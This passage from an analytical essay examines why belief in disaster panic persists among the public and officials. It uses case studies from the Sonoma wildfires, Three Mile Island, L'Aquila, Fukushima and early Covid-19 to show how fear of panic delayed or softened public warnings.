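Films may help explain why the belief lasts. In *Panic in the Streets* (1950), experts try to stop a catastrophe while hiding it from the press and the people of New Orleans. Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021) claims that every disaster film since has repeated this plot, which must be an exaggeration, but the pattern is familiar. Such films show crowds out of control and present secrecy as the responsible choice. Clarke mentions *Independence Day* and *Armageddon* as films in which people climb over friends and family to save themselves.

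Some evidence suggests that such stories matter. *Negative misconceptions about disaster behaviour through availability cascades* (Nogami, 2019) used questionnaires from 1,500 people in Japan. Those who relied on media reports and rumours believed more in panic and three other myths than those who relied on first-hand information, such as their own experience of disasters. People prone to anxiety did not believe the myths significantly more than others. Nogami concluded that the myths must have other causes too. His earlier survey supports this, since it linked the mass media to all five myths among lay people but to only one among disaster officials. Films and television may therefore explain why lay people expect panic, but they are a poor explanation of why officials do.

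Survivors and reporters also help keep the belief going without being dishonest. Clarke quotes a construction worker who was on the 34th floor of the World Trade Center's North Tower in 2001 and said of the stairwell that "it was a mass panic". He may only have meant that people were frightened, but many readers will picture a stampede even if a journalist quotes him accurately. Journalists also repeat one another's stories, as they did after the Barsebäck broadcast.

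Most people seem to expect others, but not themselves, to panic. In a representative survey of 1,006 Berlin residents, which Alkalai Tavori and Adini summarise, 62.3% expected most people to panic in a disaster, but only 6% to 11% expected to panic themselves. These forecasts conflict, and disaster research suggests that people's forecasts about themselves are more accurate. Survivors of the Station nightclub fire likewise saw panic in others but not in themselves.

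Panic is also a useful explanation for anyone who might otherwise be to blame. In 2001, police at a football stadium in Ghana fired tear gas into a crowd of about 30,000 while the exits were locked, and about 130 people died. Clarke argues that calling this a stampede draws attention away from the police and the locks. He makes the same argument about The Who concert, where the building could not cope with the waiting crowd and the organisers had failed to foresee how many people would want to get in. In their 2019 review, Drury and colleagues add that "panic" is often a judgement people make after an event and explains little about how it unfolded.

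The wish to avoid blame can't be the whole explanation, though. It accounts for a stadium owner who talks about panic, but the grand jurors who blamed the victims of the supper club fire weren't responsible for the building. They probably found panic plausible already, and that plausibility makes it a useful excuse.

Surprisingly, experience doesn't correct the belief among professionals. Alkalai Tavori and Adini suggest that emergency organisations seldom give their staff prompt feedback on whether their expectations were right. Without it, responders notice and remember what fits the beliefs they grew up with. A firefighter who expects panic may remember the one man who screamed and forget the forty people who queued. They didn't test this explanation in their survey, but it fits the finding that years of experience made little difference.

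An official who withholds a warning gets especially poor feedback. If the manager of a failing dam keeps quiet, she never learns how the town would have responded to a warning. Even if she does warn the town and everyone leaves in good order, she can credit her careful wording and go on believing that a blunter message would have caused chaos.

### When the authorities panic

People who write about panic nearly always mean panic by the public. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) instead examined people in authority, whom they call elites. They proposed that elites can fear panic, cause panic, or panic themselves. Their examples included their own research on the 2001 U.S. anthrax attacks. "Elite panic" has come to mean fearful overreaction by people in authority, including their fear that the public will panic.

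The dam manager delays a warning because she fears panic and imagines people trampling each other. The police in Ghana caused people to flee by using tear gas, whatever they intended. Officials themselves panic when fear leads them to act rashly. After Hurricane Katrina, authorities who expected looting and anarchy diverted people and supplies from rescue work to keeping order, according to several of the sources that Alkalai Tavori and colleagues reviewed.

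The idea that elites panic contradicts common opinion. All five groups in the British survey agreed that the authorities and emergency services are less prone to panic than the crowd. That may well be true of a trained firefighter at the scene, but is less obviously true of a mayor hearing rumours in an office across town. Mistakes by people in authority also affect more people than mistakes by individual residents. A frightened governor, for example, can close a road to everyone.

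Clarke and Chess call their argument "evocative, not definitive" and describe elite panic as "a controversial claim". *The Swine Flu Panic That Wasn't*, which Reason published during the 2009 outbreak, quotes the second remark and takes up the idea, arguing that most of the supposed panic was scaremongering by governments and the media. It also reports that zookeepers in Kabul had quarantined Afghanistan's only pig. That was certainly an overreaction, but zookeepers count as an elite only under a broad definition of the term.

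Other writers have broadened or narrowed the term "elite panic". *Elite Panic, Japan* (Nogami, 2018) limits it to inappropriate responses by authorities "who panic about the possibility of panic" among the public. The sociologist Kathleen Tierney's list, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Elite panic*, includes fear of minorities and the poor, an obsession with looting, and willingness to use deadly force. None of those requires anyone to expect the public to panic. In an interview excerpted in Schneier's *Elite Panic*, the writer Rebecca Solnit connects the term with a belief among elites that people are selfish and "essentially monstrous".

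The term "elite panic" is so broad that it can cover almost anything an official does wrong. If it includes secrecy, excessive force and acting on rumour, it no longer explains why an official did any of them. It is also looser than the strict definition of panic that disaster researchers apply to crowds. By that definition, a health commissioner who calmly decides to withhold test results for a week hasn't panicked, even if she fears that the public will panic.

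## How does fear of panic delay a warning?

An official who expects the public to panic can calmly decide to hold back a warning. If she follows the reasoning that Quarantelli and Dynes described, she waits until the last minute to issue it.

Let p be the chance that the hazard arrives, L the number of people at risk, and s the share of them that a warning would save. On average, a warning then saves p × s × L lives. Against this she sets the ordinary cost of warning people, C, which covers things like road accidents and lost work and which she converts into lives. She also adds the harm she expects from panic, which is her believed chance of panic, q, times the number of people a panic would kill, H. She should warn when the lives saved exceed the total cost, which means when

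p > (C + qH) / (sL)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people live below a dam. A warning would save half of them if the dam failed, but it would kill 5 people even without a panic, and a panic would kill 200 more. If the manager puts the chance of panic at 1%, she should warn once the chance of failure passes 7/500, or 1.4%. If she puts it at 50%, she waits until the chance of failure passes 105/500, or 21%. Only her estimate of panic differs, but if the water is rising slowly, waiting for the higher threshold could delay the warning by most of a night.

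Waiting also makes a warning less useful, because people have less time to leave. Suppose she waits until a warning would save only one person in ten. If she thinks panic is unlikely, she should still warn at 7%. If she thinks panic is as likely as not, her threshold is now 105%, so by waiting for a better moment she has reached a point where she would never warn.

The rule treats the chance of panic as fixed, but a late warning can raise it. If a flood is due at midnight, a warning at noon leaves people plenty of time to get out, while one at ten minutes to midnight may create two of Quarantelli's conditions for panic flight, a sudden threat and closing escape routes. At the Beverly Hills Supper Club, the pushing began only when smoke reached people who were still queuing. An official who delays a warning and then sees a rush for the exits may conclude that she was right to worry, even though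 the delay may have caused the rush.

### Announcing fires in code

In *Crowd facilities, management and communications in disasters*, Sime (1999) reviewed the Hillsborough crush and five major fires, including those at the supper club and King's Cross underground station. He linked late warnings in these disasters to misconceptions about panic, but also to the buildings' design, technology and management. He wanted managers to plan warnings around how long people take to respond and get out.

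Coded announcements to staff, such as "Inspector Sands", build a delay into the warning procedure. These codes are useful because most alarms are false, and staff can check for a fire before they empty a theatre.

But checking takes time that people may need to escape. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a theatre takes six minutes to empty and that a fire would block the exits in ten. Staff can safely spend up to four minutes checking. If they spend seven, only about half of the audience will get out. In a fire as fast as the one at the Station nightclub, staff would have no time to check.

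A coded alert to staff is therefore easiest to defend if a public alarm follows automatically after a short, fixed time. Once staff have found a fire, the only remaining reason not to tell the audience is fear of how people will react, and the drills at Monument station give little support to that fear.

### The ban on the word "tornado"

American weather forecasters avoided the word "tornado" for decades. John Finley began studying tornadoes in 1878, and by 1884 he was issuing routine forecasts for 18 regions of the country. The US weather agency NOAA counts 2,803 of these forecasts, of which 100 predicted tornadoes. Finley claimed that at least 95.6% of his forecasts were right, but always predicting no tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. This means that tornadoes occurred in only about 50 cases, so at least half of his 100 tornado forecasts were false alarms.

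In 1887 General William Hazen ended the tornado forecasts. The stated reason was that the "harm done by such a prediction would eventually be greater" than the harm from the tornado. This comparison is the same as the rule's, but Hazen applied it to every future tornado at once.

He does not mention panic when he gives his reason. Elsewhere, NOAA attributes the ban on the word to both the limits of the observing network and concerns about mass panic. The network's limits were a good reason in the 1880s, but only for as long as forecasts stayed poor. A family could not have used a forecast for one of 18 regions to decide whether to go down to the cellar that afternoon, so the forecast would have saved few lives, and even a small harm could have outweighed that benefit.

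The US Weather Bureau, which later took over civilian forecasting, kept the ban on the word "tornado". Some histories say it lifted the ban in 1938, while *The History (and Future) of Tornado Warning Dissemination in the United States* (Coleman, 2010) says it lifted the ban on the word in public forecasts in 1950. Both could be partly right, since Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Forecasters Were Once Banned From Using the Word "Tornado"* describes both outright bans and strong discouragement at various points until 1950.

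The change followed a successful tornado forecast in 1948 by Fawbush and Miller, two military forecasters at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma. Miller later wrote that he had worried nobody would employ "an idiot who issued a tornado forecast for a precise location", and had wondered whether he could get by as an elevator operator. Atlas Obscura's *Until 1950, U.S. Weathermen Were Forbidden From Talking About Tornados* reports that civilians clamoured for more forecasts when they heard about this one a couple of years later.

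### The alert that Sonoma County did not send

The wildfires of October 2017 in Sonoma County, California, are much better documented. According to the county's *October 2017 Complex Fires Emergency Operations Center After Action Report* (2018), the largest fire, the Tubbs fire, started in neighbouring Napa County at 9:43 p.m. on 8 October and crossed the county line at 10:30. It reached the outlying neighbourhoods of the city of Santa Rosa at 2 a.m. and jumped a six-lane highway into the Coffey Park area an hour later. The fires killed 24 people in the county and destroyed 5,143 homes.

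The sheriff's office sent its first warnings at 10:51 p.m. through Nixle, a messaging service that residents must sign up for. Officials also telephoned landlines and people registered with a second service, SoCoAlert. Over 24 hours they placed 171,724 automated calls, many of them repeats, and got through to 27,456 numbers, according to The Press Democrat's *Most SoCo Alert calls failed to connect in first hours*. An analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *More than 60 deaths in fires, floods expose weaknesses* (2018) found that the first calls reached fewer than 10% of the households in danger, and that people answered fewer than a third of those calls.

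The county did not send a Wireless Emergency Alert, which needs no sign-up. Zachary Hamill, the county's emergency services coordinator, said many of the half a million residents would have read only part of the message and thought they had to evacuate. Petaluma360's *Sonoma County’s emergency alerts face scrutiny in wake of deadly wildfires* reported that he feared chaos, panic and blocked roads, and quoted him as saying, "People from Cloverdale to Petaluma would have started leaving." A county spokeswoman said in *Emergency alerts get scrutiny after deadly wildfires* (Skoloff and Blood, 2017) that the alert could have panicked people who were in no danger. Sheriff Rob Giordano also mentioned panic and jammed roads in *2 Investigates* (Jarosz).

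These officials used the word "panic", but they were mostly describing the traffic from a shadow evacuation. In the rule, this harm is part of C, the ordinary cost of warning, which officials can reduce by saying who should stay at home.

That would have been difficult in 2017, because an alert could hold only about 90 characters. Suppose the county had sent this one, which just fits, at midnight: "Wildfire NE of Santa Rosa. Leave if east of Hwy 101. Elsewhere stay home, keep roads clear". Coffey Park is west of the highway, so the county would have told people there to stay in the path of the fire. Officials knew too little about the fire's direction to send a precise message safely. To send a broader one, they would have had to accept that some people would leave unnecessarily.

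If all 500,000 residents had taken to the roads, about 15 would have died at the death rate of the Hurricane Rita evacuation, which was unusually high at about three per 100,000. If 100,000 had left, about three would have died. The comparison is rough, because Rita's drivers weren't fleeing through fire, and a traffic jam in front of the flames could have killed far more people than one in Petaluma. An alert also wouldn't have saved everyone who died in the fires. Still, these estimates make the officials' forecast of chaos less persuasive.

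Christopher Helgren, the county's emergency manager, told KQED's *North Bay Fires* that "our decisions saved lives", because the roads had already jammed without a wider alert. He may be right that more cars would have made things worse. But withholding the alert did not keep the roads clear, and an earlier alert might have spread the departures over more of the night. Susan Gorin, a county supervisor, thought better alerts could have saved lives, though neither she nor Helgren could prove their claims.

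### A decision made a year earlier

Petaluma360 first reported that officials had weighed the alert while the fire was burning, and Hamill said he stood by his decision. But a month later, in The Press Democrat's *Sonoma County did not consider using mass cellphone alerts*, Helgren said that the five staff members trained to send such an alert had not discussed it that night. He had ruled it out for local disasters the year before because he doubted that it could target an area smaller than the whole county.

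The second account is somewhat easier to believe because it is less flattering to the department. It also changes what the case shows about delay. Quarantelli and Dynes imagined an official weighing the hazard against the panic as the hazard approached, but the main decision in Sonoma County came a year before the fires. The county's chief administrator, Sheryl Bratton, and a supervisor, James Gore, said they had never heard about that decision, according to The Press Democrat's *Sonoma County ‘grossly underprepared’ for scale of October wildfires, supervisor says*. Helgren and Hamill were driving back from a conference as the fires spread, and Hamill was working with dispatchers by laptop to send warnings.

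Concern about panic still affected the warnings that staff did send. California's Office of Emergency Services reviewed the county's response and found that staff had prepared alert messages for floods but not for fires. Staff had to write the fire alerts on the spot while worrying about congestion and about panicking people unnecessarily, according to Claims Journal's *California Agency Says County Officials Lacked Solid Wildfire Alert Plan* (2018). CNN reported that the reviewers advised sending a short message on time rather than a thorough one too late.

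The reviewers also concluded that Helgren had relied on outdated information about the alert system. Federal and state officials told The Press Democrat that the main phone companies had been able to target alerts since 2013. But state officials could not tell the Los Angeles Times which improvements he had missed, and phone companies were still free to send a targeted alert to a whole county. Helgren's doubts about targeting were therefore partly justified, though he drew a very strong conclusion from them.

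Much of the delay had causes other than fear of panic. State fire officials asked for evacuation calls at 10:30 p.m., but the calls did not go out until 11:35, partly because only law enforcement could order people to leave. At 11:59 the fire officials asked to extend the evacuation to Santa Rosa, but residents received no further alert until 1:05 a.m. KQED found these two gaps, which total more than two hours, in dispatch recordings. Dispatchers were handling hundreds of fire reports, and the flames damaged or destroyed nearly 80 cellphone towers, which would have stopped some wireless alerts.

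### What Lake County did

That same night, neighbouring Lake County used the same software to send Wireless Emergency Alerts, the first to about 840 phones at 2:15 a.m. The sheriff told Jarosz that he wanted to reach visitors and people who had not signed up for Nixle. The fire burned nearly 140 homes, but Jarosz reported no deaths there. Helgren acknowledged that the difference between the counties was mainly policy.

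The Lake County alert is good evidence that an alert didn't have to go to half a million people, but much weaker evidence that one would have saved lives in Sonoma County. Lake County's fire covered about 2,200 acres, while Sonoma County's fires covered more than 110,000. Giordano doubted that the same approach would suit his county's larger population and roads. Helgren also objected that phone companies did not disclose where their alerts went, so his staff could not have known who would receive one.

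Sonoma County's caution was common in California. CalAlerts' *2014 IPAWS Adoption Study Summary* reported on a survey of 40 public safety officials. About half worked in places with authority to send federal alerts, and a large majority of those places had chosen not to issue wireless alerts. The Los Angeles Times reported that dispatchers in Mendocino County delayed fire warnings in October 2017 until a supervisor had driven in to look at the flames.

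Three months after the fires, a storm sent mud and boulders down on Montecito, in Santa Barbara County, and killed at least 21 people. Officials there had relied on texts, emails and automated calls, mostly to subscribers. They doubted that a wireless alert could be well targeted or say enough, and they sent only one, shortly before 4 a.m., when the debris was already moving. The county estimated that only about 15% of people in the mandatory evacuation zone had left.

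### Warning too many people in 2019

Sonoma County reversed its policy after the 2017 fires. Jim Colangelo, who then ran its emergency department, said in Government Technology's *Sonoma County, Calif., Learns Bitter Lessons from Deadly Fire, Adopts Reforms* that the county would send alerts even if they reached more people than necessary, because the public seemed to mind that less than hearing nothing. He added that an alert in 2017 would have prompted more calls to 911 operators, who were already overwhelmed and often did not know whether a caller should leave.

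The county wrote message templates, put emergency staff on call in dangerous weather and gave other agencies access to the alert system. It sent a wireless alert about an industrial fire on 5 June 2018, as Bratton (2018) told the county court in *Response to Grand Jury Report*.

A much larger test came on 23 October 2019, when the Kincade fire started in the north of the county. About an hour later, the sheriff, Mark Essick, ordered the small town of Geyserville to evacuate. Sonoma County's *2019 Kincade Fire After Action Report* (2020) shows that evacuation orders covered 874 people that night, 44,131 on the morning of 26 October and 186,651 the next day. Officials used wireless alerts, radio, social media and sirens. The county's emergency director, Christopher Godley, said in Government Technology's *Early Evacuation Helped Firefighters During the Kincade Fire* that people needed a second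 and a third alert to confirm the first before they would move.

Almost everyone left the towns of Windsor and Healdsburg. Residents responded quickly and calmly, according to The Press Democrat's *Impact of Kincade fire in Sonoma County blunted by lessons*, and nobody died in the fire. At the death rate of the evacuation before Hurricane Rita, an evacuation of this size would have killed five or six people.

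This is fairly strong evidence against the forecast of chaos, because it involves the same county and many of the same roads. But the county had advantages it lacked in 2017. Its emergency centre was already running because of planned power cuts, the biggest evacuations came days after the fire started, and residents remembered what had happened two years before. Officials were still improvising evacuation plans.

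The county still worried about panic. It timed its evacuation decisions for daylight hours, partly "to avoid the panic and logistical issues" of earlier evacuations in the dark. This was sensible when the fire was still some distance from the towns and officials could order people out early. It would not have worked on the night of the Tubbs fire, when Coffey Park burned before daylight.

The broader warnings did lead some people to leave unnecessarily. Essick said afterwards that he did not think every area had needed to evacuate, particularly Bodega Bay, which is on the coast about 30 miles from where the fire began. He had ordered people there to leave because there was no time to draw the boundaries more carefully.

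## How have officials played down dangers to avoid alarm?

In 2017 Sonoma County warned too few people about the fires. Officials elsewhere have spoken to everyone at risk but made the danger sound smaller than they knew or suspected it was. Reassurance, an official message meant to lower concern, becomes over-reassurance when the evidence does not justify it. Over-reassurance can be hard to recognise afterwards, because an official who was wrong may simply have known too little. The most useful cases are therefore those where investigators, courts or journalists found out what officials were saying in private.

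### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, two days before the governor advised pregnant women and young children to leave. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the reactor core melted, although nobody confirmed this until years later.

That morning Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, relied on information from the utility and announced that everything was under control. By the afternoon he told reporters that the situation was "more complex than the company first led us to believe". According to Clarke, the utility's representatives did not tell the public, or even government officials, how serious things were because they were trying to "ease the level of panic and concern". Clarke does not name the person who gave this reason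 or say when they gave it.

A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny later found that the utility had tried to play down the accident on the first day despite substantial evidence that it was serious. The commission did not find a systematic cover-up, because some of the people giving out information were confused themselves. The utility did not know that half the core had melted, but it could have said that the fuel was probably damaged and that it did not yet know how badly.

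The commission also concluded that the utility had lost its credibility with officials and reporters within three days. The governor therefore had to decide whom to evacuate when he could not rely on the company that knew most about the reactor. Distrust may also have added to the shadow evacuation, since families had reason to doubt that the danger stopped at five miles. But many of them would have left anyway after hearing of a possible meltdown.

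### The reassurance at L'Aquila

Small earthquakes began shaking the area around L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, in January 2009. According to the European Physical Society's *The L'Aquila sentences* (2015), a local man who was not a scientist started predicting large shocks, and media reports of his predictions caused widespread concern. The man, a laboratory technician, based his predictions on radon gas from the ground. On 30 March a tremor reached magnitude 4.1, and Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, ordered a meeting of the government's Major Risks Committee for the next day, Physics World reported.

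Police were recording Bertolaso's phone when he told a regional official that the meeting was a "media operation" to calm people. He said the experts would explain that a hundred small tremors were better than none because they released energy.

His deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, made the same argument in a television interview recorded shortly before the meeting. He said scientists had told him that "there is no danger because there is an ongoing discharge of energy". But small earthquakes release far too little energy to remove the danger of a large one. Each whole step in magnitude releases about 32 times as much energy, so it would take roughly 2,000 tremors of magnitude 4.1 to match one earthquake of magnitude 6.3. A swarm of tremors makes a large earthquake somewhat more likely than usual, though still improbable in any given week.

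The scientists were more careful in the meeting. Science Chronicle (2016) reports that they clearly raised the possibility of a major earthquake. Enzo Boschi, who headed the national geophysics institute, thought a repeat of the city's 1703 disaster was unlikely in the short term but would not rule it out. But at a press conference afterwards, civil-protection and local officials told residents that the small shocks had not raised the risk. The committee's conclusions came out only after the earthquake.

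The earthquake struck in the early hours of 6 April and killed 309 people (Wallis, 2012, *Shocking sentence*). Many families in L'Aquila habitually went outdoors after a strong tremor and spent the night in a car or a square. Two noticeable tremors occurred in the hours before the main shock. According to the International Business Times, prosecutors argued that the official reassurances "led [the earthquake's] victims to stay in their houses". One witness, Guido Fioravanti, said his parents would normally have run outside, but that night they repeated to each other what the committee had said and stayed in.

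This is better evidence than a general statement that people felt reassured, because relatives could compare what a household did that night with what it had done before. It still depends on the memories of bereaved people, who could not be sure why someone had stayed in bed on a cold night. The trial also covered only about a tenth of the deaths, according to Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake*, so it can't show how many people across the city changed their habits.

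In October 2012 a court in L'Aquila convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The court found that the seven had negligently played down the risk of an earthquake, but news reports often claimed that it had punished scientists for failing to predict one. Mackinnon (2014), in *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case*, opened with that claim before giving the actual finding. Prosecutors argued that the defendants had failed in their duty to assess the risk properly and communicate it. A scientist could have met that duty by saying that nobody can predict earthquakes and that the usual precautions still made sense.

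The experts appealed. According to Nature's *Italian seismologists cleared of manslaughter*, their lawyers argued that nobody had proved a clear causal link between the meeting and what residents did, and that the scientists were not responsible for De Bernardinis's statements. In November 2014 the appeal court cleared all six. It upheld the conviction of De Bernardinis, the official who had told the public there was no danger, but cut his sentence to two years. According to the geophysics institute's own account, INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, confirmed the six acquittals on 20 November 2015 and left De Bernardinis's conviction in place.

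### Radiation forecasts at Fukushima

Japan had spent about $140 million on SPEEDI, a computer system that forecasts where the wind will carry radioactive material from a damaged nuclear plant. After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, the Fukushima Daiichi plant could no longer transmit its data, so nobody knew how much material was escaping. SPEEDI's operators assumed a standard release of one becquerel per hour, a tiny amount. The figures on the map rise in proportion to the release, so the forecast could show the plume's direction and which places would get more material than others, but not the dose.

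An Associated Press investigation found that officials ordered at least 18 special forecasts in the first 24 hours. One, issued at 3:53 a.m. on 12 March, showed the plume drifting over the town of Namie. The nuclear regulator received it, but Prime Minister Naoto Kan and Namie's mayor did not. Kan later told parliament, "I had no idea what sort of information was available."

That morning the government told everyone within ten kilometres of the plant to leave. About 400 people gathered at a primary school just outside the zone, where many cooked and ate outdoors. The mayor later sent some of them by bus to Tsushima, a district to the north-west that was also in the forecast path. About 8,000 Namie residents took shelter there. One of them, Kazushige Takahashi, told the Asahi Shimbun for *Without SPEEDI, residents fled in direction of radiation* that he had assumed officials would issue instructions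 if there was any danger. Children were playing outside, and most people thought only about how far they were from the plant.

The silence in these first days seems to have come mostly from confusion. In *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station* (2012), the government's Investigation Committee found that the agencies with the forecasts had neither used them to plan evacuations nor considered publishing them, because the forecast maps did not show actual radiation levels. Fukushima Prefecture also received forecasts and threw most of them away. Its governor apologised in May 2012 and said his staff had overlooked them among many other documents, according to *Fukushima governor apologizes for radiation forecast fiasco*.

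From 15 March, confusion alone is harder to blame. Reporters asked the science ministry for the forecasts that day. Staff showed the minister and his deputies a projection that assumed the reactors would release all their radioactive material at once, sending highly radioactive clouds over north-eastern Japan. According to an internal document dated four days later and quoted in the Japan Times' *Ministry hid data on fallout from public* (2012), the ministry's leaders decided that the predictions "could by no means be released to the public".

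The Investigation Committee concluded instead that they had made no concrete decision. Its interim report had included a participant's remark that publication could cause "unnecessary confusion", but the committee deleted the remark after others at the meeting effectively denied it. An early decision to withhold is still quite plausible, because a document from the same week is usually better evidence than memories from months later. The next day the ministry's leaders agreed that the Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body, should run the system and publish its results. The commission did not understand that it had taken over, so each body could think publication was the other's job.

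The commission published a first map on 23 March. By mid-April officials had almost agreed to withhold forecasts based on hypothetical releases, because they thought these would confuse people. On 25 April the chief cabinet secretary, Yukio Edano, overruled them and ordered that everything be published, and the agencies finished doing so by 3 May.

Goshi Hosono, the Japanese prime minister's adviser on the nuclear crisis, said officials had held back radiation forecasts for fear of "creating a panic", according to *Anger in Japan Over Withheld Radiation Forecasts*. His other explanation, given to The New York Times for *Japan Held Nuclear Data, Leaving Evacuees in Peril*, was that the data were incomplete and inaccurate. Toshiso Kosako, a scientist who resigned as a government adviser, blamed the delay on a reluctance to take responsibility for expensive evacuations.

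The government also withheld a worst-case study that Kan received on 25 March. Quintana (2012) reports that if events at the plant had gone completely out of control, the authorities might have had to evacuate people up to 250 kilometres away, including the 35 million in greater Tokyo. A senior official said they had decided to treat the study "as if it never existed". Hosono said the government had wanted to avoid "excessive and unnecessary worry". The government had a better reason for delay here than with the Namie forecasts, because the study described only a possible event and people would have had time to leave. But foreign companies were asking at the time whether it was safe to keep their staff in Tokyo, and a foreign ministry official repeatedly refused to discuss the worst case with them.

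Officials' public statements were often mild. Edano repeatedly said that the radiation would have no immediate effects on health. The utility and the regulator described the fuel as partly damaged until late May, when they admitted that several reactors had probably melted down. In 2016, an inquiry for the utility found that the company's president had told staff not to use the term "core melt".

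In June 2012 Edano apologised for the government's failure to use radiation maps made by US aircraft, according to *Japan officials failed to use US data on spread of Fukushima radiation* (2012). Japanese agencies had received the maps by 20 March 2011. The United States published them about two days later, but the science ministry did not link to them until 30 March. A senior regulator said his agency had given little thought to sharing them. According to Asahi Shimbun's *Science ministry admits failings in handling of SPEEDI data*, the ministry accepted part of the blame over the SPEEDI forecasts in July 2012, but argued that it had followed the disaster plan and that the forecasts might not have been reliable.

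### How much radiation did evacuees receive?

Some of Namie's residents fled straight into the plume, as many accounts describe, but they were not the most exposed. Ohba, Ishikawa and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstruction of residents’ thyroid equivalent doses from internal radionuclides*, combined a model of the plumes with questionnaires on where children had been each day. The table shows their estimates for 100 children and teenagers from Namie. The doses are from inhaled radioactive iodine, calculated as if each child were one year old.

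| Where they went | Share | Median thyroid dose (millisieverts) |
|---|---|---|
| Left early for distant places, through Tsushima or a nearby village | 55% | 0.3 |
| North to the cities of Minamisoma and Soma | 16% | 2.9 |
| Tsushima, and still there on 15 March | 7% | 5.9 |
| In Namie or just north of it when the 12 March plume arrived (two groups) | 22% | 11 and 21 |

Children who stayed in Tsushima received about twenty times the dose of those who only passed through. But the highest doses came from the plume of 12 March, before most of the arguments about publication had begun. To protect these children, someone would have had to pass on the forecast within hours.

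Even the higher doses were fairly low. With short-lived isotopes included, only one in twenty of Namie's children would have received more than about 30 millisieverts, though that figure could be as high as about 62. Japanese guidance proposed giving iodine tablets at 100 millisieverts. Tests in late March on children in three other municipalities found none above the screening level. The delay exposed people to radiation they could have avoided, but these figures don't suggest that it made many people ill.

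### Could people have used the forecasts?

Haruki Madarame, who chaired the Nuclear Safety Commission, dismissed SPEEDI's output as no better than "a mere weather report". Parliament's inquiry, the Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, agreed that without data on the release the forecasts were not reliable enough to set evacuation zones. The Investigation Committee thought the forecasts were still useful for deciding which way people should go.

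In *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, Chino compared SPEEDI's forecasts with readings from monitoring posts around the plant. The forecasts generally got the plume's movements right, but their timing was off by up to about three hours and they did badly in nearly still air. Before 7 a.m. on 15 March, the regulator received a map that correctly predicted contamination to the north-west by evening. Chino works for Japan's atomic energy agency and has an interest in defending this kind of modelling, but the readings support him. The science ministry trusted a forecast enough to send a monitoring team north-west that day. The team measured 330 microsieverts an hour in Namie, a rate at which someone outdoors would reach the usual annual limit for the public in about three hours.

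The forecasts would have been harder to use on 12 March because the wind kept changing. SPEEDI predicted that the plume would blow out to sea until noon, south in the early afternoon, west from 3 p.m. and north-west to north from 4 p.m. If an official had told people at 2 p.m. to avoid the south, that advice would soon have needed correcting. But the forecasts could also have helped with timing. People could have left in almost any direction during the morning, and those who remained could have gone indoors before the wind turned.

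Nobody could draw a precise boundary from these maps, as the critics said. But a family choosing between two roads needed much less precision, and a weather report would have helped them.

### Covid-19 in Wuhan and Washington

Private and public statements from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic can be compared almost day by day. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, China, warned former classmates in a private chat group about patients with an illness like SARS, a coronavirus disease that had killed hundreds in 2002 and 2003. The next day the city's health commission announced 27 cases of pneumonia and said it had found no clear evidence that the disease spread between people. On 3 January police made Li sign a reprimand accusing him of spreading false statements that disturbed public order.

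On 14 January Ma Xiaowei, the head of China's National Health Commission, told provincial officials in a confidential teleconference that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS and that the virus might be spreading between people. The next day an official of the national disease-control centre said on state television that the risk of sustained spread between people was low. On 18 January a Wuhan neighbourhood held a banquet for about 40,000 families. The government confirmed on 20 January that the virus spread between people, and closed off Wuhan three days later.

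If infections double every three days, an invented but plausible rate, they quadruple during a six-day delay. Officials may have delayed partly because they were unsure how the virus spread, but Ma's private assessment was much graver than what the public heard. Police cited public order when they reprimanded Li. That is a broader concern than panic, since a government can fear criticism or unrest without expecting people to panic. Wuhan's mayor later said he could not release information without permission from higher authorities. Li died of the disease in February, and the police withdrew the reprimand in March.

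On 7 February 2020, US President Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the coronavirus travelled through the air and was deadlier than even a severe flu. On 26 February he told the public that the country's 15 cases would soon be "close to zero", and on 9 March he compared the virus with ordinary flu. On 19 March he told Woodward in a recorded interview that he had always wanted to play it down: "I still like playing it down, because I don't want to create a panic." Woodward published the interviews that September.

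This is unusually direct evidence, because Trump gave the reason during the crisis rather than in a later defence of his record. It doesn't show what he thought fear would lead to, which could have been stampedes, empty shops or a falling stock market. He had acted against the virus by restricting travel from China at the end of January, but someone who believed his public statements in early March had little reason to cancel a family gathering. Shortages of tests and many other failures also affected the death toll, so nobody can say how many deaths his words caused.

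### When reassurance is worse than silence

When officials say nothing, people rely on their own habits and guesses. That could be dangerous in Namie, where people judged their safety by distance and took the lack of instructions to mean that there was no danger. In L'Aquila, silence would have been safer than De Bernardinis's confident reassurance, because many residents already had a sensible precaution of their own, and such reassurance can persuade people to give one up.

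Milder words are harder to object to because they may be true. Edano's statement about immediate health effects was probably accurate, but the main worry about low doses of radiation is cancer years later. The Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission thought his words gave the public a false sense of security, and that his failure to explain why evacuation was urgent caused much anxiety. Listeners would have felt safer than they should unless they noticed the word "immediate", which would have made them wonder about later effects.

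Selecting which data to publish is sometimes reasonable. A map that assumes a reactor has released all its radioactive material could badly mislead people who think it shows today's radiation. Officials can reduce that risk by printing the assumption above the map and saying how likely it is. The plan to withhold such maps in April 2011 had another weakness, because the public already knew the maps existed and could imagine something worse than they showed.

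Reassuring the public can also make it harder for officials to prepare for an accident. In 2006 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission began reviewing its disaster guidelines in light of new international standards. According to the Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, the safety commission feared that new protective measures would worry residents who had repeatedly heard that nuclear power was safe, and that they might then oppose a plutonium-fuel project. It did not introduce the standards in any substantial way, and the review was still going on when the tsunami struck in 2011.

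### Effects on trust

People often warn that playing down a danger destroys trust, as Alkalai Tavori and colleagues do in their review, but few studies have measured this.

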